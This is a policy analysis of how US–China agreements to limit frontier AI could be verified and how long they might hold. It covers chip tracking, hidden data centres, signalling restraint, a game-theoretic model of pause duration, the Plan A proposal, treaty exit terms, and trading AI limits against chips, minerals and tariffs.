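Restricting data links looks like the best near-term compromise. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions in text exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict their connections to other groups, without needing to see any code.

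These tools all work only at sites that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known sites. They concluded that finding hidden sites is the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty limits undeclared groups to 16 H100s, about 600 times fewer.

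A state could also spread a training run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. If training across them cost 30% more than training in one place, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Records of existing chips are less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.12 million chips to China without identifying the owners. Whistleblowers could reveal small sites that satellites miss, though coming forward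 would probably be safer in the United States than in China.

### Monitoring that falls mostly on the United States

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will improve itself until the United States has vastly superior AI, and threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid a war that could go nuclear, the two governments agree that China may verify the slowdown. Most of the monitoring happens in the United States because most of the chips are there. China might also receive access to the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

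This scenario is meant as a possible future, not a forecast. It is set in early 2026, which passed without any such system. But the bargain could still arise later, and it makes some sense for both sides. The United States keeps its chips and perhaps its lead. China gets a warning if that lead is about to grow suddenly, along with shared benefits that compensate it for staying behind.

Washington's first problem would be security, because in this scenario the state that receives the inspection reports is also the one threatening to attack. A map of American data centres and their power supplies would help China attack them, much as inspections of Saddam's palaces would have helped his enemies. Chinese inspectors might also steal the model, giving China the technology that the deal was meant to slow down. Washington could hardly let Chinese staff move freely through its laboratories, but it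 might accept network devices and a neutral data centre that reported only whether a training run had broken the rules.

A second problem is that the United States would be slowing down while China's laboratories faced little monitoring. If the American lead were seven months and American progress stopped, China could catch up in about seven months at its current pace. Washington would need to know how fast China was moving and how many chips it had. Negotiators could apply the same monitoring rule to every AI chip in both countries, though at the present seven-to-one ratio of compute, around seven-eighths of the monitoring would still take place in the United States.

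The shared benefits might also be worth less than they seem. If Chinese models trail by six to eight months, access to an American model that old would give China little it didn't already have. Newer models would be a better reward, but sharing them would give up more of the American lead.

Washington probably wouldn't accept such a deal today, given Trump's opposition to anything that would stifle AI. It could become acceptable if the president believed the threat of war was real, or wanted American laboratories to slow down for safety reasons anyway. In the second case, the United States would lose much less by letting China verify the slowdown, because it would be slowing down with or without a deal.

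### Signalling restraint before a treaty

A state can try to reassure a rival without letting inspectors in. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This kind of restraint lets American AI development continue and is meant to make China or Russia less likely to attack out of fear.

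Ordinary promises are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make them too. Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and a restrained president may have an aggressive successor. They compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | Example | Why a rival might doubt it |
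|---|---|---|
| A cost paid only if the state breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary |
| A cost paid now, whatever happens later | Spending on safeguards | An aggressive state would pay it to avoid being attacked |
| A cost paid later, whatever happens | Maintaining those safeguards | An aggressive state would also pay this |
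| A cost paid now that the state recovers by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A nonrefundable payment of 20 would prove little about a government's intentions, since an aggressive one would still expect to gain 80. But if attacking meant losing a deposit of 120, it would have no incentive to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. It would be hard to make the deposit large enough and to stop a powerful United States from taking it back by force.

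The most convincing signal would be to make an attack impossible, for instance by building AI that could not help design certain weapons. But developers cannot yet reliably control what their models will do. A rival would also need intrusive inspections to check for secret models, and signals were supposed to avoid such inspections.

More modest measures may still help. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, or end the secrecy waivers that limit which of its members hear about certain weapons programmes. Patell and Guest think several such steps together might be enough, because a rival would be unsure whether AI could bring dominance and whether Washington would want to use it that way. This seems plausible for preventing a desperate attack, but it is a weaker basis for a capability limit, because Beijing could believe that Washington would never attack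 and still object to falling behind.

Some signals are riskier than others if the rival doesn't respond in kind. A pledge or a vote in Congress sacrifices little AI capability. Keeping chips abroad is riskier, because the host might give in to pressure from China. If the United States had 70 units of compute to China's 10 and lost 10 of its units this way, its advantage would fall from 7:1 to 6:1. Removing a military skill from American models would be a bigger loss if China kept that skill in its own. Some signals could also backfire. Beijing might take new rules for AI weapons as evidence that such weapons were close and that it should hurry.

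Washington should therefore start with steps that it can reverse, or that are useful even if China does nothing. For example, Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. This would reveal almost nothing now and make later inspections less dangerous.

### Signs that a state will refuse a verification plan

Negotiators can test a verification plan by asking their own armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies whether they would accept it at their sites. American officials discovered too late that they could not accept their own INF proposal. If a negotiator's own military wants exemptions for its data centres, the other side's military will probably want them too, and the plan has to work with those exemptions.

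A rival's objections can also help explain its motives. A government that accepts a chip count but refuses access to a few buildings may be protecting other secrets, as Iraq was. Negotiators could offer a sensor or a neutral inspector for those buildings. If the government rejects even a method that reveals only a yes or no answer, it is more likely to be cheating, although it may just distrust the equipment. Such distrust makes plans that require one country to rely on chips designed by the other especially likely to fail.

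A government is also likely to refuse inspections if the state asking for them is sabotaging the same facilities or threatening to bomb them. The government then has good reason to think the inspectors will help choose the targets.

Some plans will fail because a government cannot name the office that would receive inspectors and answer their questions. The Asia Society found in June 2026 that China had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and that several American agencies were competing for the role.

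## Estimating how long an agreement could last

Even if both sides accept the inspections, a state may refuse an AI limit because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A rival that gains power under an agreement can break it or demand better terms by threatening to break it.

### Why a fair deal can fail when power is shifting

James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A declining state may attack a rival that has no plans to attack it, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger.

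Suppose A and B share 100 units of wealth a year for two years. If A starts a war in the first year, it has a 70% chance of taking everything in both years, and the war costs each side 10 units. War is therefore worth 130 to A (0.7 × 200 − 10). By the second year, B will have grown so much that A would have only a 20% chance of winning. War would then be worth 10 to A (0.2 × 100 − 10), so B would offer it no more than 10. Even if B gives A all 100 units in the first year, A can expect only 110 from peace, so it goes to war.

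Both would prefer a deal that gave A 135 units over the two years and B 65, since B can expect only 50 from the war. But A would have to receive 35 of its units in the second year, when B would have no reason to hand over more than 10.

If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could count on 40 units in the second year and 140 in total, so it would keep the peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down. He applied this argument to disputes over sources of future power, such as strategic territory. AI could also be a source of future power.

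For an AI limit, the alternative to agreement is continuing to race rather than going to war. A country that is ahead may prefer to keep racing if it expects the limit to let its rival catch up, however good the first year's terms are. A freeze may not remove this incentive, because each side's ability to break out of it can grow even while neither side advances.

### The least monitoring that works and the most that states will pay for

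In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how long such a freeze could hold. The model has a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Its inputs are illustrative. No evidence supports its assumptions about how much the two governments value survival and power, and the dates it produces are not forecasts.

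Each country values survival at 1 unit and control over the future at 4. It expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers its payoff by 0.8 units, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What the country does | What its rival does | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses (cooperation) | Pauses | 10% | 2.5 |
| Advances (breakout) | Pauses | 20% | 3.2 |
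| Advances (race) | Advances | 40% | 1.0 |
| Pauses (waiting) | Advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, cooperation is worth 90% of 3 units (survival plus half of control), minus the cost of 0.2. The four values are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance.

With monitoring, a country may discover that its rival is cheating in time to resume its own programme. It would do so because racing is worth more to it (1.0) than waiting (0.6), and both countries would then get the race value of 1.0. If *P* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*P*. Complying is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice when *P* is above about 32%.

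Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a country that cheats, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383. Monitoring therefore deters cheating only if *m* is at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement has to satisfy both conditions:

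0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 0.0556

This is possible only if the window *w* is at least 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring the two countries would pay for leaves a cheater with a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months. A president who had to defend the agreement in public would probably want cheating to be less likely to succeed.

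### Why the response window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower slows down and has to rely on its own research.

More compute makes that research faster, and in the model compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A breakout that begins later therefore takes less time, although the leader's visible advantage hasn't changed.

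| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

If the leader can respond at once, its window equals the follower's catch-up time. That time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, they start to prefer racing earlier, at month 10.9.

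Under this kind of pause, detection of cheating has to get faster over time. A system that detects a breakout within ten months would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, because the follower would then need only 8.61 months to catch up.

### How relative position changes the date

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
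|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | No agreement |
| Leader would win 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
| Leader would win 55% | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

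A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, which is less than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would need only 3.45 months and could at least begin.

The leader's odds in a race affect how much the follower gains from an agreement. If the leader would win 55% of control instead of 50%, the follower gains 1.44 from cooperating rather than racing, down from 1.5, and 2.32 from a successful breakout rather than racing, up from 2.2. The follower then has more reason to cheat and less reason to pay for monitoring, so the window has to be 8.94 months. Gan gives each side the same share of control under an agreement as in a race. If the follower's share were larger under the agreement, the date would move back.

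A long lead therefore has two opposite effects. It gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, but it probably also improves the leader's odds in a race. Gan doesn't link the two, so we can't tell from the model which effect is stronger.

For an agreement to begin, a follower that relies entirely on its own research must be at least 11.6 months behind if its compute equals the leader's, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. For a follower seven months behind with one-seventh of the compute, roughly China's position today, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 11 months and an agreement that could hold until about month 10. Diffusion would shorten both periods, and national chip totals are only a rough proxy, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They still imply that a deal that also let China buy many more chips would not last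 as long unless it came with better monitoring.

### How far to trust the dates

These dates depend heavily on the assumed values. If control over the future were worth 8 units instead of 4, the required window under the same formulas would be about 8.9 months, and cooperation could last only until about month 11. So a government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance would be a less reliable partner than one that expects a temporary advantage.

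How long an agreement could last also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The 40% risk in a race is lower than in the scenario Gan used to estimate catch-up times, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that higher risk, the leader would rather wait than resume its programme, so its threat to respond is not credible at first. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. A leader that thinks a race would very likely end in catastrophe may therefore be unable to deter a rival by threatening to race.

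Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position if it is overtaken during the pause. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The early date makes sense only if a state could use a temporary lead, for example to attack networks.

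The model sets the leader's own breakout time at 12 months instead of calculating it. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation can last only until month 12.4.

Other omissions are harder to quantify. In Gan's model, there are only two countries, inspectors raise no false alarms, and inspection costs money but exposes no secrets. If exposing secrets did as much harm as the expense of inspection, the burden of monitoring would double and there would be no agreement. On the other hand, Gan considers one review date at a time, and two countries that expected to renew the deal repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating.

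Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, because if each expects the other to advance in secret, each does best by advancing too. Cooperation is possible when the conditions on monitoring are met, but whether it happens also depends on what each government believes about the other.

The general result is more reliable than the dates. If a state can use growing amounts of compute in secret, a pause gets harder to protect over time, even when everyone complies.

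### Whether parity would help

China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in April 2026, argues from the history of nuclear weapons that serious talks on controlling AI will not be possible until Beijing has capabilities comparable to Washington's. It also warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to resort to sabotage.

In the meantime, it recommends that a country whose model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art should pause while others improve their defences. The United States would pause first, and China would promise to do the same if it ever pulled ahead. That promise is subject to the commitment problem, because China would have to keep it when the country had least need to.

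The arms control record gives the parity argument only partial support. The Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers by the time it signed SALT I, but Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty as the weaker party. The weaker side can also be more eager for a deal, in which case the leader is the one that has to be persuaded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a proposal for a US–China deal on AI assumes that China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

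In Gan's model, equal odds in a race make cooperation easier. If two countries are equally exposed to a breakout, the window they need is shortest when each would win half of control. Equal ability to break out makes cooperation harder, because either of two countries with the same models and compute could take the lead on the first day of cheating. Whether cooperation can hold, and for how long, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

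Nuclear parity was easier to accept because a few hundred extra missiles would not have let either superpower disarm the other. AI parity would be similar if a lead of several months brought no lasting advantage, but it would make a pause more fragile if such a lead were decisive.

Parity probably helps most with getting a deal signed, because the former leader has less to give up and the follower no longer fears being locked into second place, but it makes the deal harder to keep. The approach to parity may be the worst time for a deal, since the leader expects to be weaker next year and so has the reason to act early that Fearon described.

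### Plan A and its five-year pause

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed proposal for a long pause. The proposal, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would slow AI research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Each declares its compute, and auditors from the other side watch the data centres. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they go on to superintelligence.

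Five years is more than three times Gan's baseline of 18.9 months. If Gan's calculation is extended to a five-year pause, cooperation could hold only until about month 37, even at half the monitoring cost. Plan A would also make the rivals more alike, because companies would have to publish their research and other countries would catch up.

But the two proposals differ over how much compute a cheat could use. Gan assumes the follower could continue its whole research programme in secret. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, the AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that new ones would go straight from the factory to monitored sites. It estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

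Gan's equations give a similar answer for such a small project. If a country hid 1.5% of its compute, used all of it for research and never added to it, it would need about eight years to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first year. A five-year pause is plausible under those conditions. Negotiators should therefore watch how much compute each side could use without the other noticing, and whether that amount is growing.

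It is doubtful that auditors could find 98.5% of the chips. Outside researchers have located only a small share of them, though governments could demand records those researchers cannot see. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist and core work on some has not started. Friedman also objects that verification cannot explain why either state would stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

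Economic growth alone could cause such a change. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. This would extend the agreement from AI research to much of the economy, making it harder to accept.

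If the deal collapses, the race would also resume at a much higher speed, because both sides would have more compute. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, expects them to have 10 or even 100 times as much by then as they would have had without the delay. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who already thinks a race would almost certainly end in disaster, but a great deal if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept AI progress slow.

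Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if one side breaks it. In Forethought's example, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while they receive coded messages from China. This would ease the commitment problem, because neither side could keep the compute it gained by waiting. It could not completely restore the old balance, though, because Chinese laboratories would keep anything they had learned from published American research.

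Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who proposed the plan put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. The plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make more powerful AI safe. Astral Codex Ten, however, argues that the two countries should finish within a decade or two, because agreements collapse and dangerous AI gets easier to train on hidden chips. These problems could undermine the pause before anyone finds a way to make more powerful AI safe.

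### Writing the exit and renewal terms

An agreement's text also affects how long it lasts. In a 2026 paper on limiting frontier AI, Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found that none specifies a condition under which its purpose would be fulfilled. Most have either a fixed term or no end date, and describe how a dissatisfied state may withdraw.

| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | How it ended |
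|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START | 15 years | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty even though it had an unlimited term, and Russia suspended its participation in New START three years before that treaty expired. Leaving out an exit clause would do little to make an agreement last longer. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, but a great power that wants to leave can stop complying.

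Finke recommends a first term of five years for an AI limit. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. The proposals would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.

Scher and colleagues set no end date. One of their conditions for lifting the limits is expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. This condition fits the agreement's purpose better than a date does, but experts may never agree, and a state that benefits from the limits has a reason to prolong the disagreement. A fixed date is easy to check, but as Finke points out, companies can prepare for a burst of development once the date passes.

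Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The concern is that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might keep the members bound by the limits until the outsider had caught up. Between members, a longer period would be safer because it gives those that stay more warning, though no notice period protects them from a rival that cheats instead of leaving.

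Finke's five years and Gan's 18.9 months apply to different kinds of agreement. Finke's cap on training compute would let models keep improving, while Gan's estimate is for a complete pause. But a five-year agreement that relied on the threat of a restart should have much earlier review dates. If each stage of a pause were no longer than the follower's catch-up time, a follower that broke the pause could not overtake the leader before the next scheduled restart. On Gan's figures, the first stage could last 12 months, the second 8.6 and the third about 6.5. The leader would have to inspect thoroughly before each renewal, or it might renew the pause while the follower was already running a secret programme.

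At each review, the parties would need to update their estimates of how much compute each could use undetected, how quickly a rival could catch up using that compute, and how long the other side would take to notice and respond. If a rival could catch up before the other side responded, the parties could add inspections, slow the growth of compute or let the pause end early. Gan found that, of the inputs tested, compute growth and the cost of monitoring most affect how long an agreement could last.

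Drafters also have to decide what happens if the parties disagree at a review. If the limits lapse unless both governments renew them, the state that expects to do better in a new race can demand concessions in return for renewing them. If the limits continue unless both agree to lift them, the state that prefers the limits can demand concessions instead, and the other has more reason to cheat or withdraw. A state that expects to lose out at a review may refuse to sign the original agreement. The parties can reduce this risk by setting the terms of the second stage in that agreement, including how much compute each may add, so that they have less to bargain over after power has shifted.

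## Trading AI limits against chips, tariffs and security disputes

A state that expects to lose from an AI limit may still sign it if it gets something it wants on another issue. Making agreement on one issue depend on terms in another is called linkage. The United States and China are already bargaining over chips, tariffs, minerals and Taiwan, so they could link an AI limit to any of these. But linkage can block a limit that both countries would accept if it ties that limit to a dispute they cannot settle.

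### How another issue can rescue a deal or sink it

In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that states can pair an agreement that mostly benefits one side with another that mostly benefits the other. The side that gains more from a single agreement could instead compensate the other in cash, but governments find such payments hard to defend at home.

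In a hypothetical trade, the United States would lose 3 units from an equal ceiling on training runs, and China would gain 5. The United States would gain 5 units from a guaranteed supply of Chinese rare earths, and China would lose 2 because it would give up a means of pressure.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling on training runs | −3 | +5 |
| Guaranteed supply of rare earths | +5 | −2 |
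| Both together | +2 | +3 |

Washington and Beijing both gain from combining the ceiling with the guarantee, though Washington would reject the ceiling alone and Beijing would reject the guarantee alone. The exchange works because each state gives up something worth less to it than to the other. If the guarantee were worth only 2 units to Washington, Washington would still be 1 unit worse off and would refuse.

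In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), James Sebenius treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, and showed that adding an issue can prevent an agreement as well as make one possible. Suppose Beijing also demands an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. China would gain 4 units from this and the United States would lose 6, bringing the American total down to −4. If Beijing insists on all three terms, the talks fail, although both sides would have accepted the first two.

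Sebenius drew on the United Nations negotiations over the law of the sea. The resulting 1982 convention combined navigation rules that the United States wanted with seabed mining rules that it rejected. The Reagan administration refused to sign it, and the United States has never joined.

Every added issue also brings people who can block the deal. If Congress had an 80% chance of accepting an AI limit and an independent 70% chance of accepting the trade terms, a package that needed both would have a 56% chance of passing. The odds improve only if the new issue brings supporters, such as exporters who would lobby for an AI limit because their tariff relief depended on it.

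### What past linkages achieved

Studies of signed treaties cannot show whether linking issues helps states reach agreement, because they leave out the talks that failed. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) covers both successful and failed negotiations over European alliances from 1860 to 1945. Poast matched talks in which a state offered trade concessions with otherwise similar talks in which none did, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. However, matching accounts only for measurable differences, and governments may have offered trade mainly when they already expected to succeed. The states he studied were also seeking allies, whereas Washington and Beijing would be making concessions to a rival.

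In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Christina Davis studied US negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. She found that Japan and the EU opened their farm markets more when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link gave industrial exporters a reason to oppose the farm lobby, and a formal agenda made it harder for governments to drop agriculture later. AI talks have no comparable structure. The US–China trade truce is a set of temporary suspensions, and either side can let one lapse while keeping the rest.

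The Cold War offers closer parallels, because the parties were rivals and the issues included weapons. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted progress on arms control and trade to depend on Soviet help elsewhere, above all in Vietnam. The administration delayed the SALT talks until November 1969 in the hope of getting that help, but Moscow kept arming North Vietnam. In May 1972, the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before Nixon was due in Moscow. Soviet leaders received him anyway and signed SALT I, because both sides wanted the arms agreement despite the war.

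A narrower link worked better. In 1970, West Germany signed a treaty with Moscow that accepted Europe's post-war borders, but refused to ratify it until access to West Berlin was satisfactorily settled. The Soviet Union agreed to a settlement in September 1971, and the West German parliament approved the treaty the following May. Moscow had the power to grant access to Berlin, but it did not control North Vietnam's decisions about the war.

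The Jackson–Vanik amendment shows how a legislature can disrupt a finished bargain by adding a condition. In 1972, Nixon promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs as part of a trade agreement. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then wrote a law denying normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. It took effect in January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement that month. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The amendment was not the only cause, since emigration had begun to fall before it passed and Congress had also capped export credits. Congress did not lift the restriction for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. A foreign government has less reason to make concessions if it doubts that the legislature will deliver the reward.

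Kissinger also recognised a second kind of linkage, in which a great power's actions on one issue affect its relations on others, whatever its negotiators intend. The SALT II treaty failed this way. In 1979, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the Senate would not approve it while a Soviet brigade remained in Cuba. The brigade turned out to have been there for years. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December then ended the treaty's chances in the Senate, although the treaty's terms had not changed. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise block an agreement on AI limits, even if the agreement did not mention Taiwan.

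### What the three powers could offer

A concession works well in exchange for AI limits if the recipient values it highly, the giver can stop providing it when the recipient cheats, and it does not itself shift the balance of power in AI.

| Item | Who wants it | Can the giver take it back? | Effect on the AI balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 chips | Chinese AI companies, Nvidia | Future sales only | Raises China's compute |
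| Chips rented abroad | Chinese AI companies, foreign data centres | Yes, but not the models trained on them | Raises the compute China can use |
| Rare earths and other minerals | American manufacturers and armed forces | Future shipments only | Small unless supply stops |
| Lower tariffs | Exporters in both countries | Yes | Very small |
| Farm and coal purchases | American farmers and miners | Future purchases only | None |
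| Delayed arms for Taiwan | Beijing | Yes, but Taiwan cannot recover the lost time | Large if it led to Chinese control of Taiwan |
| Sanctions relief for Russia | Moscow | Yes, but not money already earned | Small unless it covered chips |

The right concession also depends on which state the AI limit would hurt. An equal ceiling on compute would hurt the United States, so China would have to offer concessions in return. China would want compensation for a freeze, but selling it advanced chips would undo the freeze.

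### Chips, sold or rented

After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on exports at half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

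Bessent blamed a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to Mint, and said China was trying to develop competing chips. But Chinese companies seem to want the H200. A server with eight of them cost about $900,000 in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Beijing is limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports.

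Washington therefore cannot expect much in return for more H200 licences while Beijing is turning away chips it could already buy. Newer Nvidia chips might tempt Beijing more, since servers containing them sold for more than three times as much. But the more useful a chip is for frontier AI, the more its sale would reduce the American lead.

Even the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about 30% to China's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If nothing else changed, the American advantage would fall from 7:1 to about 5.4:1.

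The United States could not take those chips back if China later broke an AI limit, but it could reduce the risk by delivering them in instalments. If it spread 600,000 chips over a two-year agreement, it would send 25,000 a month and could stop as soon as it found a violation. China would keep the chips it had already received, but it would have complied for most of the time it was receiving them.

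Rented chips are easier to cut off, and Washington has just restricted them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, says its rule of 16 November is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip sales. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That amount equals about 750 H100s or H200s, and the rule also covers Russian companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Separately, most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American-owned users.

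BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so Washington could allow more rentals while China kept to an AI limit and fewer if it cheated. The timing would also suit a bargain, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

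The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a court struck down the rule, Chinese companies would regain access without Beijing giving up anything.

Beijing already treats the US rule on remote access to advanced chips as part of the wider relationship. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the rule departs from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

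### Minerals, tariffs and farm goods

China's strongest economic leverage is its control of minerals. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to American chip controls. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

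Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's system of export controls remains in place. Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales to the American military. Beijing could therefore offer to suspend the ban for longer, or to require fewer licences, without losing the ability to restrict exports later.

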